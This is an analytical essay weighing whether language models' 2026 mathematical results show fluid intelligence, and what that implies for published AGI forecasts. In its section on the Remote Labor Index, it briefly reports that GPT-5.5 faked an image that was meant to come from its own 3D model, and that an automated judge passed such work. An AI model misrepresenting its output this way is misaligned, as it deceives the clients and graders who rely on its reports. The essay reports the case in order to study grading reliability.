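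Castelvecchi's *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (2026) overstates the comparison in its title. People solved all ten problems only because the organizers chose problems that somebody had already solved. The ten contributors work in different fields, and few of them could have solved the others' problems quickly.

Johannes Schmitt, a member of the ETH team, says that on some of the three unsolved problems the systems lacked one unexpected idea that the human solution used to close the last gap. On others, he says, they had the right overall approach but couldn't complete the details. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, thinks the unsolved problems tended to be further from the existing literature, in their subject or in the ideas needed for the proof, and doubts that they were necessarily harder.

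We would expect this if models depend heavily on coverage. Problem 2 fits the same pattern, since several models solved it by adapting a published solution to a similar problem. They copied phrases line by line in places and never cited the paper. Much of a solution may therefore come from existing work even when the answer is new.

Still, three problems are a very small sample, and Lauren Williams judged their distance from the literature after seeing the results. In a later round, specialists could rate that distance before any model attempts the problems. If success fell steeply with distance among problems of similar difficulty, the case for coverage would be much stronger. A new round would also test better models, since the June test allowed only those publicly available by the end of May.

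### Known techniques or new ideas

The August 2026 essay *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, published on security researcher Bruce Schneier's website, sorts AI's mathematical results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. Its main example of the first kind is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about equations built from polynomials. The counterexample was hard to find but quick to check.

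Computers found counterexamples long before language models existed. Leonhard Euler had conjectured that at least five fifth powers are needed to add up to another fifth power. In 1966, Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin searched by computer and found that four are enough:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

Nobody would say their program has fluid intelligence. The essay suggests that the AI found the Jacobian counterexample by combining extensive search with a learned intuition about where to look.

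The essay treats the unit distance result as an application of known techniques. It argues that an expert in algebraic number theory who had looked for a counterexample would probably have found one, but that no such expert had a reason to work on this problem. A language model, however, is trained on text about both the problem and algebraic number theory.

If mathematics had 100 fields, there would be 4,950 pairs of fields. Someone who knows three fields well can look for connections in only three of those pairs. A model that knew all 100 moderately well could find many connections that people had missed, even if it were worse than a specialist at judging any one of them.

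OpenAI's October proof of the weaker Riemann hypothesis supports this reading. It relies on hidden connections between old concepts, although mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new ones. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it partly used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". This looks like a case for Benson-Tilsen's missing update. The proof should raise our estimate of what the models can do and lower our estimate of how much conceptual invention the problem required.

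Other mathematicians, including Maynard, see more originality. The number theorist Arul Shankar said the unit distance proof showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Yates compares the Riemann proof to AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake and later admired. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, instead compares it to Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 by brute force and led to little else. He writes that, as far as he has heard, nobody has yet found a new technique or concept in the proof. But he wrote this two days after the proof's release, and Williams considers the proof still too long and rough for anyone to tell.

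The two readings are closer than they seem. The August essay grants that choosing a direction and recognizing an unexpected connection are forms of creativity. Both also fit Cattell's definition of fluid ability as perceiving relations in new or old material. The techniques in the unit distance proof may all have been stored knowledge, but nobody had written that they applied to this problem.

Most human mathematics also applies known techniques. In 1837, Pierre Wantzel settled a question from ancient Greece by translating geometry into algebra. He proved that no method using only a ruler and compass can divide every angle into three equal parts. In a March interview quoted by Williams, Tao said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. Few people would have dismissed the connection as mere recombination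 if a person had found it.

So using known techniques doesn't by itself show that a model lacks fluid intelligence, unless we say the same of most mathematicians. But connecting known facts and techniques is weaker evidence of fluid intelligence in a model than in a person, because the model had many more of them to connect. In May, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto was puzzled that models with superhuman knowledge and strong reasoning weren't already making big discoveries. A person who knew that much would probably have made several. The discoveries since then have removed much of the puzzle, but we can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from better reasoning and how much from longer searches.

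Litt adds that nobody knows what makes people good at mathematics, or whether they have some "secret sauce". *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) makes the related complaint that Tao's lecture describes what happens to a proof after it is found, from checking to its place in textbooks, but leaves open which kinds of creativity produced it.

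### Solving problems and inventing concepts

Most of the 2026 results answer questions that people had already posed. Benson-Tilsen's prediction was about concepts, and mathematicians distinguish introducing a concept from answering a question. General formulas give the solutions of quadratic, cubic and quartic equations, but in the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no such formula exists for equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained which equations have formulas by studying how their solutions can be rearranged, and he introduced the concept now called a group to do so. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's framework transformed algebra.

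Solving a problem can also require new theory. Andrew Wiles, for example, had to develop many new tools to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. A hard problem can therefore indirectly test whether a model can form new concepts. The October proof is informative in this respect because it introduced no new concepts, although mathematicians had thought the problem would require a new theory.

In May, François Charton of Axiom Math, a company that develops AI for mathematics, said that theory building was "completely out of reach right now". Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, knew of nothing interesting that AI had done in category theory, one of the most abstract fields. The August essay likewise found no substantial new framework. All three judgements came before the Riemann proof. In July, the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman predicted that within a few years AI would be superhuman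 at mathematics, including at proposing conjectures and insightful definitions.

The Riemann proof might contain new concepts that nobody has recognized yet. One sign would be an intermediate definition that is still needed after attempts to simplify the proof and that mathematicians then use on other problems. There is already some evidence that the method is reusable. McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that within ten days Axiom had extended it to a broader hypothesis for whole families of number systems, relying on three published theorems that nobody had yet checked by computer. But a reusable method isn't necessarily a new concept. Alpöge himself concludes that mathematicians still lack the right concepts, and he takes any real difficulty as a sign of a poor setup.

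Tao considers theory building at least as important as problem solving. He also notes that the models' training data come from centuries of work in which mathematicians restated results, found better proofs and incorporated the results into general theories. Without concepts such as the theta lift, Claude would have had much less to combine. The 2026 results are therefore good evidence that models can use human concepts in surprising new ways, but they provide little evidence about whether models could have developed such a body of concepts themselves.

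### Finding a proof and understanding it

Many mathematicians complain that nobody understands the Riemann proof. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's sketch of the argument read as if an insane person had written it. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight they can share, and that this one doesn't yet do so.

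That complaint is about the proof's value to mathematicians, not about how much fluid intelligence went into finding it. Someone can have a brilliant idea and explain it badly, and readability doesn't guarantee good reasoning. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, a colleague announced a 940-page proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found that it rests on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

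A proof can be hard to understand because it consists of a huge number of separate cases, which would suggest brute force. The 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, for example, relied on a computer to check well over a thousand configurations of maps. A proof can also be hard to understand because it combines deep ideas from many fields, or because nobody has edited it. Alpöge first said that the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would take over 250,000 pages in ordinary mathematical writing. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later said this was a joke, that the real figure was about 60,000, and that he expected most of the proof to turn out to be unnecessary.

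He seems to have been right. Within days, a group at Anthropic working with Claude rewrote the Lean code in about 300,000 lines, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo published a 45-page outline of the shorter version. A mere list of cases would be hard to shorten that much, so the argument probably has a structure that people can learn. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University has published a 73-page account that identifies the steps he still takes on trust. As mathematicians work through those steps, they should be able to tell whether the proof depends mainly on a few powerful ideas or on a very large number of routine ones.

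## What the dispute implies for forecasts of general intelligence

Forecasters who think current methods already produce general reasoning mainly have to estimate how much more computing power and training AGI will take, while those who think models mostly reuse human work have to estimate how long researchers will need to find whatever is missing. Farrell and colleagues don't expect bigger models to become agents. They think another kind of system might, but they don't estimate when. Chen and colleagues have no arrival date to forecast, because they think models already meet their definition of general intelligence.

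### Published estimates

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen gave his first estimates in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, and he and Abram Demski compared estimates in a dialogue in July 2025. Two co-founders of DeepMind have made more recent forecasts. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reports Demis Hassabis's forecast, and Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports Legg's.

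| Forecaster | Date | What the forecast is about | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen | 2023 | A system that affects the world as humanity did, by figuring out how to figure things out | 3–10% within 10 to 15 years, median about 2075 |
| Benson-Tilsen | July 2025 | AGI from the AI companies' current lines of work | Under 4% by 2030 |
| Demski, at the start of the dialogue | July 2025 | General intelligence that rapidly improves itself without limit | Around 50% by 2029 |
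| Demski, at the end | July 2025 | The same, before 2030 | About 30% |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |

Some of these forecasts are compatible. Suppose that in 2027 a model can do the paperwork, planning and study of an ordinary office worker but never produces an idea that changes a field. Legg's forecast would have come true, and Benson-Tilsen would say that AGI hadn't arrived. Hassabis's forecast conflicts with Benson-Tilsen's because Hassabis includes scientific creativity in his definition of AGI and proposed the 1911 test to check for it. Hassabis and Legg can see unreleased models, which most forecasters can't, but they also help run a company that benefits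 when people expect AGI soon.

Benson-Tilsen warns that his numbers are rough guesses. The 4% was an upper limit, and in the comments under the dialogue he put his own probability at about 0.5% to 1%. He wouldn't find much to discuss with someone who said 10%, but with someone who said about 25%, he would expect to be able to work out where they disagreed.

Demski's estimate fell when he worked through the steps. Computing power for the largest training runs would grow 568-fold between July 2025 and July 2030 if it kept growing about 3.55-fold a year. He gave superhuman AI by 2030 at most a 10% chance from that growth alone. Most of his 30% estimate depended on new training methods about as important as human feedback or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers had introduced those two in late 2022 and late 2024, so he expected only one or two more before AI itself would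 have to speed up the research. He also expected the chance per year to drop sharply after 2030, because companies couldn't keep multiplying their spending.

### Why little fluid intelligence need not mean a distant AGI

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that current methods are enough for AGI, and that if they are, AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2030. If they aren't, she gives researchers a 10% chance of finding and using the missing ideas by then. Her forecast is

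0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 31%.

Benson-Tilsen then persuades her to lower the first number to 10%, and the forecast falls to 17%. But suppose she also decides that the missing ideas are easier to find than she had thought, and raises the chance of finding them from 10% to 50%. Her forecast is now 53%, much higher than at the start, although she thinks less of today's models.

Even if AI systems have little fluid intelligence, it doesn't follow that AGI is distant unless the missing ability is also hard to supply. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, from early 2026, shows how much experts disagree about how hard one such ability, continual learning, is to achieve. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, consider it a major bottleneck. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said there was some evidence that it is "not as difficult as it seems", and his colleague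 Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

One obstacle is that training a network on something new tends to overwrite what it already knew, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Nested Learning, a method Google published in November 2025, lets some weights change quickly and others slowly, and a small model built this way forgot less. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method was not a breakthrough. In his view, a system that learns as people do would also have to collect its own training data and figure out what problem it is trying to solve. Douglas's deadline is nearly up, and the memory systems that helped models on ARC-AGI-3 would fulfil his prediction only if it is read loosely, because they preserve the models' reasoning but don't change their weights.

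The number of missing ideas also matters a great deal. Benson-Tilsen suggested that a model of his forecast could start from Erlang distributions, which describe how long it takes for a given number of events to happen if they occur at random but at a steady average rate. If useful ideas arrive at an average rate of λ per decade, the chance of getting at least k of them within ten years is

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(k−1)/(k−1)!).

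The table applies the formula to three invented rates.

| Missing ideas | One idea per decade | Two per decade | Ten per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 86% | over 99% |
| 2 | 26% | 59% | over 99% |
| 3 | 8% | 32% | over 99% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 5% | 97% |

At a rate of one new idea per decade, AGI within ten years is likely if one idea is missing and very unlikely if five are. At ten per decade, that difference hardly matters. Benson-Tilsen accepts that AI could speed up this kind of research, but thinks it unlikely to more than double the speed. Someone who expects a tenfold speed-up can agree with him about everything else and still expect AGI soon.

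### Whether stored skill can automate AI research

Demski thinks AI could greatly speed up research without being creative. He gives the example of a professor whose design for a thinking machine takes several generations of graduate students thirty years to build. If AI could build it in a few weeks, the professor would soon know whether it worked and could try something else. People would still supply the new ideas. Demski also believes AI research has long suffered because nobody combines the insights of individual papers into one system, a job that needs wide knowledge more than originality.

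Benson-Tilsen replies that the ideas that matter come from deep knowledge and long struggle, and that most researchers never have one. As far as he knows, the AI companies aren't working on them, so doing their current work three times faster wouldn't help. He compares Demski's extrapolation to watching the number of horses on a carriage double repeatedly, from one to eight, and concluding that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles became far more powerful only through several inventions that had nothing to do with horses.

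Demski answers that fields differ in how much they depend on rare insights. In his experience, a programmer can often make an algorithm ten or a hundred times faster through a series of small improvements. AI research also gives quick feedback, since researchers can try an idea and see whether it works. That seems right for ideas that affect short tasks, but for an ability that shows only after years of work, such as building up a new theory, each trial would take much longer.

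Since the dialogue, AI has taken over much of the work at one leading company, Anthropic. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026), which draws on a securities filing, reports that the company's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic estimated in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

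These figures don't measure how much faster the research itself is going. Suppose coding takes 40% of the time on a project, and the rest goes into choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding twenty times faster, the project still takes 0.60 + 0.02 = 62% as long as before, so research goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would raise that only to about 1.7. The 26% figure is a closer measure, but it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and doesn't show whether Claude led the routine projects or the ones that needed new ideas.

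Estimates of how much AI speeds up coding vary widely. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Anthropic's staff estimated in April that AI made them four times as fast. METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measured a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times in a study of programmers. METR thinks this is too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

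The forecasting group behind the update uses such figures to predict when companies will have an "automated coder". AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's simplest model assumes that the coding speed-up, minus one, grows exponentially:

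months remaining = doubling time × log₂((speed-up needed − 1) / (speed-up now − 1)).

Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, estimates that AI currently doubles coding speed, that an automated coder requires a twentyfold speed-up, and that the gain over unassisted speed doubles every five months. These figures imply an automated coder about 21 months (5 × log₂ 19) after mid-2026, in the spring of 2028. Starting from the higher of METR's figures, 1.2, instead of 2 adds only a year. The result depends much more on whether the gain keeps doubling, and the main evidence for that is a series of surveys of Anthropic's own employees. A forecaster who expects models to get stuck on the less routine parts of programming would reject this assumption.

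An automated coder could still be poor at choosing experiments. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at "research taste", meaning judgement about which research to pursue. The test used questions with checkable answers, so it may not cover the judgements Benson-Tilsen cares about, which take years to prove right or wrong.

These uncertainties leave room for a wide range of forecasts, but the recent ones have mostly moved closer. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first quarter of 2026. The author of Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* nearly doubled an estimate of the chance that AI research and development will be fully automated by the end of 2028, from around 15% to just under 30%. ("SWE" stands for software engineering.)

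### Whether progress follows the supply of data

Someone who thinks models have some fluid intelligence but much more stored skill might expect neither a sudden AGI nor a long wait. On one hypothesis, AI will improve in each field about as fast as developers can get training data for it. This assumes that developers are running out of general human text and that training in one field helps only a little in others, so they would have to generate or collect data for each field separately.

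The cost of data differs enormously between fields. A computer can run thousands of programming attempts a minute and check them automatically, while a medical trial may yield one result per patient after months. The hypothesis therefore predicts that:

- programming and mathematics will improve much faster than other fields;
- work that companies can simulate, or record as customers use their products, will come next, including many business tasks and perhaps some robotics;
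- fields that need slow and expensive experiments, such as medicine, will lag unless large stores of data already exist, as they do for protein structures;
- companies will spend heavily on data for particular fields, and abilities will stay uneven.

The mathematical results of 2026 support the first prediction. The Remote Labor Index is a harder test because it consists of real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, product design, animation and audio. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's work on each project with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

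When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reported a score of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, though the index's developers now list it as 15.8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The best score rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, mostly on work that no program can reliably check. That counts against the idea that progress outside mathematics and programming must be slow. But better models account for only part of the rise. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the July tests gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent to criticize its work. The budget was $50 per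 project for most models and $150 for Fable 5.

Developers may also have gathered data on this kind of work, though outsiders can't check whether they did. If they did, the hypothesis would be right that progress needs data for each field, but companies could supply that data faster than it implies.

Reliable grading is scarce too. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that was supposed to come from its 3D model. A judge can catch this only by opening the design software and inspecting the 3D model. A company that trained agents with the automated judge would teach them to produce convincing fakes, so it may still need human graders in these fields.

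### Measures of task length

Another common measure is the length of task a model can complete. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (Schubert, 2026) reported in May that this length was doubling every three months. At that rate it would grow sixteenfold in a year, for example from one working day to more than three working weeks. Redwood Research expected that by the end of 2026 models would complete difficult software tasks that take humans years or even decades, if the tasks are easy to verify and need few new ideas.

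We can't use these task lengths to date AGI by asking when models will manage a year-long task of any kind, because that assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety found that agents succeeded about as often on the long freelance projects as on the short ones. In minutes, agents could finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time video game, which can be quick jobs for a professional. This unevenness fits the data hypothesis, though limits in hearing and reaction speed may explain these two failures equally well.

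Schubert thinks the trends in task length and in AI companies' revenue now put the burden of proof on people who expect AGI to take very long. In a comment on his post, Yarrow Bouchard objects that we can't extrapolate a trend into the distant future unless we know what causes it. If we extrapolated from a car's present acceleration, we would predict that it will eventually exceed the speed of light. Benson-Tilsen likewise asks why success on more and more tasks should lead us to expect success on truly creative ones. The trends are good evidence about next year's performance on similar tasks. But METR's tasks are unusually well defined, as Schubert acknowledges, so performance on them is weaker evidence about messier work.

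*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026) calls the nature of the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. The best attempts to measure the gap are still odd experiments, such as a real café where an AI manager deals with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

### Shortcomings nobody has foreseen

At an earlier live debate between Demski and Benson-Tilsen, an audience member named Mateusz compared progress in AI to whack-a-mole. He argued that Benson-Tilsen can name a weakness of language models and Demski can suggest a way to fix it, but after several rounds Demski should expect more weaknesses that nobody has thought of yet. Mateusz borrowed this argument from debates about AI safety, where people use it against optimists who propose a separate fix for each danger.

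Demski thinks the argument works for safety but not for AI's abilities. Developers may not survive to correct one dangerous flaw they missed in a superintelligent system, but if a model turns out to be bad at something, they can try again as often as they like. He adds that they don't have to fix everything, because a model with many odd weaknesses could still be good enough at AI research to take over fixing the rest.

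The history of the ARC tests supports him. Each version exposed a weakness that models then overcame, after about five years for the first version, roughly a year for the second and six months for the third. But unlimited attempts don't guarantee an early success. If ten unforeseen weaknesses remain and developers discover each one only after fixing the previous one, they will need five years at six months per fix. Developers also have to notice a weakness before they can work on it, and Benson-Tilsen worries about abilities that short tests don't reveal.

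### How the predictions have fared

Benson-Tilsen's three explicit predictions have had mixed results. Nobody has matched current models with 300 times less data, though few have tried. Models haven't clearly produced many new concepts that mathematicians find interesting, but it is too early to tell what the latest proofs contain. If mathematics counts as science, Claude's largely unaided result on the zeros of the zeta function is a strong counterexample to his prediction that models wouldn't do insightful science on their own.

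Benson-Tilsen had also warned against extrapolating the rise in abilities that came from human data. Anyone who took this to mean that progress would soon slow down was wrong, at least up to December 2026. But he had allowed for other sources of progress. In a comment on the dialogue, he said he wouldn't be very surprised if self-driving cars soon worked or AI took over jobs like managing vending machines. The rise in the Remote Labor Index is therefore compatible with his view, even if it fits the views of other sceptics badly.

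One of those sceptics, a reader commenting on the same dialogue in 2025, argued that models were terrible at acting on their own and pointed out that Claude couldn't run a vending machine business as well as a high school student. The reader also made a clearer commitment, agreeing that success on realistic software tasks of 8 to 16 hours would be a reason to change sides. Models have since far exceeded that length on software tasks that are easy to verify.

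Demski imagined that by mid-2027 AI would mostly handle programming and mathematics well when an experienced person directed it. That had largely happened by the autumn of 2026. He gave such a world about a 30% chance of producing strongly superhuman AI within a few more years, and it is too early to judge that estimate. In mid-2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that real progress was 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years. The group had also expected China's government to have consolidated the country's AI projects by then, which had not happened.

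The data hypothesis was right about programming and mathematics, but the freelance results make its slower versions less likely. Its prediction about fields with expensive data is still unresolved, and would be easier to test if developers published how much data they collect for each field.

Legg's forecast is due at the start of 2028 and Hassabis's by late 2029. If by then a model can do most of what an ordinary person can do at a desk but has not introduced an important concept, people will probably disagree about whether Hassabis was right. He could make that disagreement less likely by specifying now what a model would have to do in the 1911 test and how much help it could have.
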